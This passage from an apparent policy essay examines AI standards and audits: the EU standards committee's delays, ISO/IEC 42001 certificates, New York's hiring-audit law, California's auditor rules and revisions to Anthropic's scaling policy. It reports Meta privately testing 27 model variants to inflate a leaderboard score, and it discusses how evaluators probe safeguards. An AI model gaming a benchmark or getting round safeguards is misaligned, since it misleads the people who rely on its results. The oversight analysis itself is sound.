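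A large company with offices in several countries can also gain more representation by joining the standards body in each one. One anonymous participant recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, and later realising that they all had the same line manager. By Goldman's reasoning about dependent experts, those seven opinions should count as roughly one. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission cited the committee's code of conduct as a guarantee of transparency. But that code also contains the ban on naming other participants, which prevents outsiders from noticing when several of them work for the same company.

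The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that most experts it consulted saw prohibitive barriers to civil society taking part in standards-setting, including the time required. It also doubted that technical standards could settle the legal and political questions in the EU AI Act. One such question is how much bias is acceptable in a hiring tool, which more engineers or meetings would not help to answer.

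The standards were due in August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported that April that they would not be ready until 2026. Adam Leon Smith attributed the delay to the complexity of the subject, a shortage of resources, and the need for agreement in an unusually large and varied committee. In October 2025 the governing boards tried to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have standards ready by the end of 2026. If the public enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus.

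Companies argued that they could not obey rules whose details did not exist yet. The EU gave them more time in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Duties that were due to apply from August 2026 now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices begin on 2 August 2028. Europe had to postpone the law even after giving up some of the consensus that makes a standard legitimate.

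### What a certificate covers

Some standards describe how an organisation should manage itself, and others describe how to measure something. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management standard. An organisation that follows it has to adopt an AI policy, assign clear responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct its mistakes. It can leave out any of the standard's 38 suggested controls if it justifies the omission. To get a certificate, it hires an accredited certification firm to check that these practices exist and operate. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks.

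A test standard sets out a procedure. ISO/IEC TS 4213, for example, specifies how to measure the performance of software that sorts things into categories, so that two laboratories testing the same software on the same data should report comparable figures. It doesn't set a minimum level of performance.

| A reader's question | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Report that follows a test standard |
|---|---|---|
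| Does somebody have the job of managing AI risk? | Yes, within the part of the organisation covered | Not addressed |
| How often does the system fail? | Not addressed | Yes, under the stated conditions |
| Could another team repeat the measurement? | Not addressed | Usually, if it can get the system and the data |
| Is the system safe enough to use? | Not addressed | Only if someone has also set a justified limit |

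Management standards are easier to agree on than test standards, partly because test standards need an agreed measurement, and many properties of AI don't have one. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* outlines a draft standard on bias that his working group was writing, with "help welcomed" written next to the heading "Measures of bias". Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to concentrate on processes, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

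A certificate is still somewhat useful. A company with no one responsible for AI risk is unlikely to manage it well, so a customer choosing between two suppliers can reasonably prefer the certified one. But a minister can learn almost nothing from the certificate about whether a model helps people make weapons.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

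The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool picks 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a very low ratio complies as long as it publishes the figure.

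For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents in late 2023. The students searched employers' websites, LinkedIn and Indeed for up to 30 minutes per employer, as a determined job applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice, including 11 that had published both. Even trained students found the search frustrating, and typically clicked through 17 to 19 pages without success.

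The evidence doesn't show that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the team's emails said it did not.

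If only the 18 employers with published audits used covered tools, compliance with the audit duty would be 100%. If 200 employers used them, it would be 9%, and if all 391 did, just under 5%. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closest. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations for a missing document. For example, an employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have chosen not to publish its audit.

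There is some evidence for the last of these. A low ratio could support a discrimination suit, which can cost the employer far more than the maximum fine for breaking Local Law 144, about $547,500 a year. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that several clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also thought that many, if not most, tools on the market would fall below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports did. One employer had removed a report with two low ratios before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

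Economists describe an unravelling in which firms disclose because others take silence as a bad sign. That fails here because a silent employer may have nothing to report. New York could have avoided much of the problem by requiring every large employer to file a one-line statement saying whether it uses a covered tool, with a penalty for lying.

The published audits have problems too. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 of them over about 16 months and found that missing information about candidates could conceal a violation. Suppose a tool picks 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and also picks 10 of 60 candidates who didn't state their sex. If those 60 were all women, the rate for women would be 55 in 160 and the ratio would be 0.69. This is an extreme assumption, but an auditor who leaves the 60 out is also making an assumption,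 and a reader may not notice it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported on how the city enforced the law. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 employers' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also tested the complaints system by calling the city's hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Enforcement relied on complaints, so the low number of complaints showed little about how many employers were breaking the law. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations.

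This evidence strongly supports the narrow conclusion that a law can require an audit, a publication and a notice without giving the public much reliable knowledge. It does not show whether New York's law reduced discrimination, because researchers have no figures from before the law took effect and no comparable city. The students also looked mostly at employers that hire university graduates.

Frontier AI is easier in one respect, because the few companies that build the most capable models are well known. But developers can still have discretion over what the rules cover, such as when they decide whether a new model differs enough from the last one to need new tests.

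### What current rules ask of assessors

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI allows that decision. It calls for developers of the most capable models to have qualified independent evaluators test them. A developer can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Developers send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act binds all five companies, and the Commission has been able to fine violators since August 2026.

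California took a different approach in September 2026 by regulating the auditors. From 2029, AB 1405 will make it illegal to sell certain AI audits without being on a state register. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not assess their own earlier work, and nobody who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months may take part. The 12-month rule addresses people who move from a developer to an auditor. It does less about auditors who hope to join the developer later, though the law's general ban on interests that impair objectivity may cover them.

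The companion law, SB 813, creates a higher grade of auditor called an independent verification organisation. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), such an organisation may charge the company it assesses market-rate fees, but not fees that depend on the result. It must report its methods and funding changes to the state every year and explain any redactions. However, no developer has to hire one. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quoted one of the sponsors as saying that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", but the two laws still allow a developer to assess itself.

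According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was building its own audit system while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses this by directing the state to follow existing standards where practicable and to accept audits done for similar purposes. OpenAI supported both laws. Nine days after signing them, Governor Gavin Newsom moved up some of their deadlines and asked for advice on stationing auditors inside frontier companies.

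The Associated Press reported that six technology companies promised in the White House Accord of 29 September to adopt internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump presented this as self-policing. NDTV noted that the accord is legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

| Instrument | Who chooses and pays the assessor | What the public can see | Who can punish |
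|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer | A summary of the results | The city, up to $1,500 per violation per day |
| EU code of practice and AI Act | The developer | A summary, where necessary | The European Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | The register of auditors and the criteria for verification organisations | The state, which can strike off an auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General |
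| White House Accord | Apparently the company | No enforceable duty to publish | Nobody, in law |

In every row of the table, the assessed party chooses its assessor. The same arrangement produced many false readings among Gujarat's factories. California's ban on fees that depend on results is sensible but doesn't remove the problem, because an auditor paid a flat fee still wants the client to hire it again.

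### When a measure becomes a target

A government could fix that by assigning auditors and still get poor information, because any written rule has limits. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Wright and colleagues cite him to explain why employers might look for ways around the 0.8 threshold.

AI developers have done something similar with rankings. In April 2025 Meta promoted its Llama 4 model with a high score from LMArena, a site where visitors vote on which of two answers they prefer. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the public version later ranked far lower. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the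 highest score would have overstated that variant's quality. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest would be about 10 points too high on average.

A safety threshold in law would create the same incentive with much more money at stake. The usual answer is to keep the test questions secret and change them often, which makes it harder to score well without the ability or safeguard being tested. Targets can also work when the people being judged cannot see in advance what they will be compared with. Gujarat's auditors became more accurate when their pay depended on matching readings that someone else would take later. Goodhart's observation is therefore a reason to choose targets carefully rather than to abandon them.

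### When checking becomes a ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's system for checking itself instead of the work it does. Organisations respond by producing the records that auditors like to see. The audit then reassures people even though nobody has checked the work itself.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Starting that May, a gap in its biological classifiers left its human-feedback platforms unfiltered for 11 months. A customer who took the certificate as evidence that the safeguards were working would have been mistaken during that time. The certification firm may have done nothing wrong, because its job was to confirm that Anthropic had a system for managing risk. That job did not require it to test whether the classifiers blocked dangerous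 questions on every route into the model.

Power's argument can be taken too far. Routine paperwork helps people find out later who knew what, and Anthropic could measure its gap because it had kept the old exchanges. In New York, the trouble was partly too little routine. The city department had a workbook for reviewing audits and a technology office to consult, but its staff used neither. An institution can reduce the risk that audits become ritual by making its auditors test at least one safeguard themselves on each visit and report what happened.

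### Skill that no manual contains

Some tests depend on knowledge that the tester cannot fully explain. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Riding a bicycle is the standard example.

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian laboratory already had working. No laboratory he studied succeeded from written sources alone. The successful ones had been in personal contact with people who had built one, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved, though contact did not guarantee success. One wire had to be short, which the early builders did not know. Those who closely copied a working laser kept it short by accident, while others could follow the published description faithfully and end up with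 a laser that didn't work.

Elicitation is probably the closest parallel in AI evaluation. A careful newcomer could follow all of NAAIMES's guidance on automated tests, but that guidance doesn't cover AI agents or attacks on safeguards. Results there depend heavily on a tester's sense of when a model is stuck and what to try next, so a beginner who follows the manual and fails to break a safeguard has learned little about it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes a similar gap in New York's rules, under which the auditor largely decides how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

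But tacit knowledge can sometimes be written down. Once the laser builders understood why the wire mattered, they could specify its maximum length. Evaluators can likewise put much of what they know into shared software, and AISI's free Inspect program already contains some of it. The rest has to be taught in person, so an institute that wants another to repeat a difficult test should lend it a member of staff for a few weeks, along with the instructions. This makes the repeat somewhat less independent, so the visiting expert should teach the method and leave before the scoring.

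### Rules that a company writes for itself

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first well-known safety framework, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training or deployment if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise in its old form. Semafor reported that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

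Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe. It also said that its tests were more ambiguous than it had expected, so it often could not show that a model was clearly above or below a threshold. It added that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the best-resourced state hackers, were probably more than one company could achieve alone. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

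These are serious arguments, and the one about ambiguous tests fits the measurement evidence well. But the danger of pausing alone was foreseeable in 2023, and the 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without any. A promise to stop matters most when the company has a lot to lose by stopping. Anthropic revised its promise as that moment approached, and outsiders who had relied on the pause as a safeguard had no say in the change.

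In Anthropic's defence, it made the change openly, which is better than keeping a rule on paper and ignoring it. The risk reports have also exposed it to criticism it could have avoided, including METR's finding that one report did not adequately support its conclusion. Rigid rules would cause problems too, because a threshold in this field can become meaningless within a year.

The law can make safety frameworks harder to rewrite without forbidding changes. California's SB 53, from 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The current framework is therefore enforceable, but a developer can still replace it with a weaker one. Requiring developers to announce a weaker rule six months before using it would be a modest improvement, because regulators,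 customers and staff could respond while the old rule still applied.

### What works alongside rules

New York's experience supports investing in people who can judge evidence. The comptroller's staff found far more problems than the city did. Some may not have been real violations, but the gap is hard to explain unless the reviewers differed in skill or effort. A regulator of frontier AI could directly measure how well its reviewers find problems by giving them a few reports with planted errors and counting how many they catch.

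Surprise checks cost less than most alternatives. The comptroller's staff discovered the broken complaints system by making telephone calls, and reading the city's procedures would not have revealed it. An AI regulator could do the same by sending harmless test prompts through a developer's ordinary products, contractor platforms and cloud partners to see whether the safeguards respond. The regulator would need to arrange this with the developer beforehand so that nobody mistook the test for an attack, but it would not need to say when the prompts would arrive.

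Staff often know about a failure before any auditor does. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report serious risks, but such protection works better for a clear report to a named authority than for the everyday conversations in which an evaluator learns where to look. The dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed concerned this everyday kind of contact. A contract could reduce the uncertainty by listing what staff may discuss with an evaluator without asking permission.

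Liability gives a company a reason to care about safety beyond passing the audit, because a court can consider whether the company behaved reasonably as well as whether it followed the rules. How much an audit should count in court is hard to decide. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. This would have given developers equally strong reasons to get certified and to look for the most lenient certifier. The final law says only that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit, so a judge or jury can still consider how good the audit was.

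Liability can also make companies secretive, as it seems to have done in New York, where a published ratio could become evidence against the employer. Lawmakers could limit this effect by making it more expensive to hide a bad result than to publish it. Liability is also a weaker deterrent for the worst outcomes, since a company cannot pay more than it owns. American law deals with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring operators to carry insurance. If frontier developers had to do the same, their insurers would want to see the unredacted test results before setting a price, though insurers have little experience pricing catastrophes.
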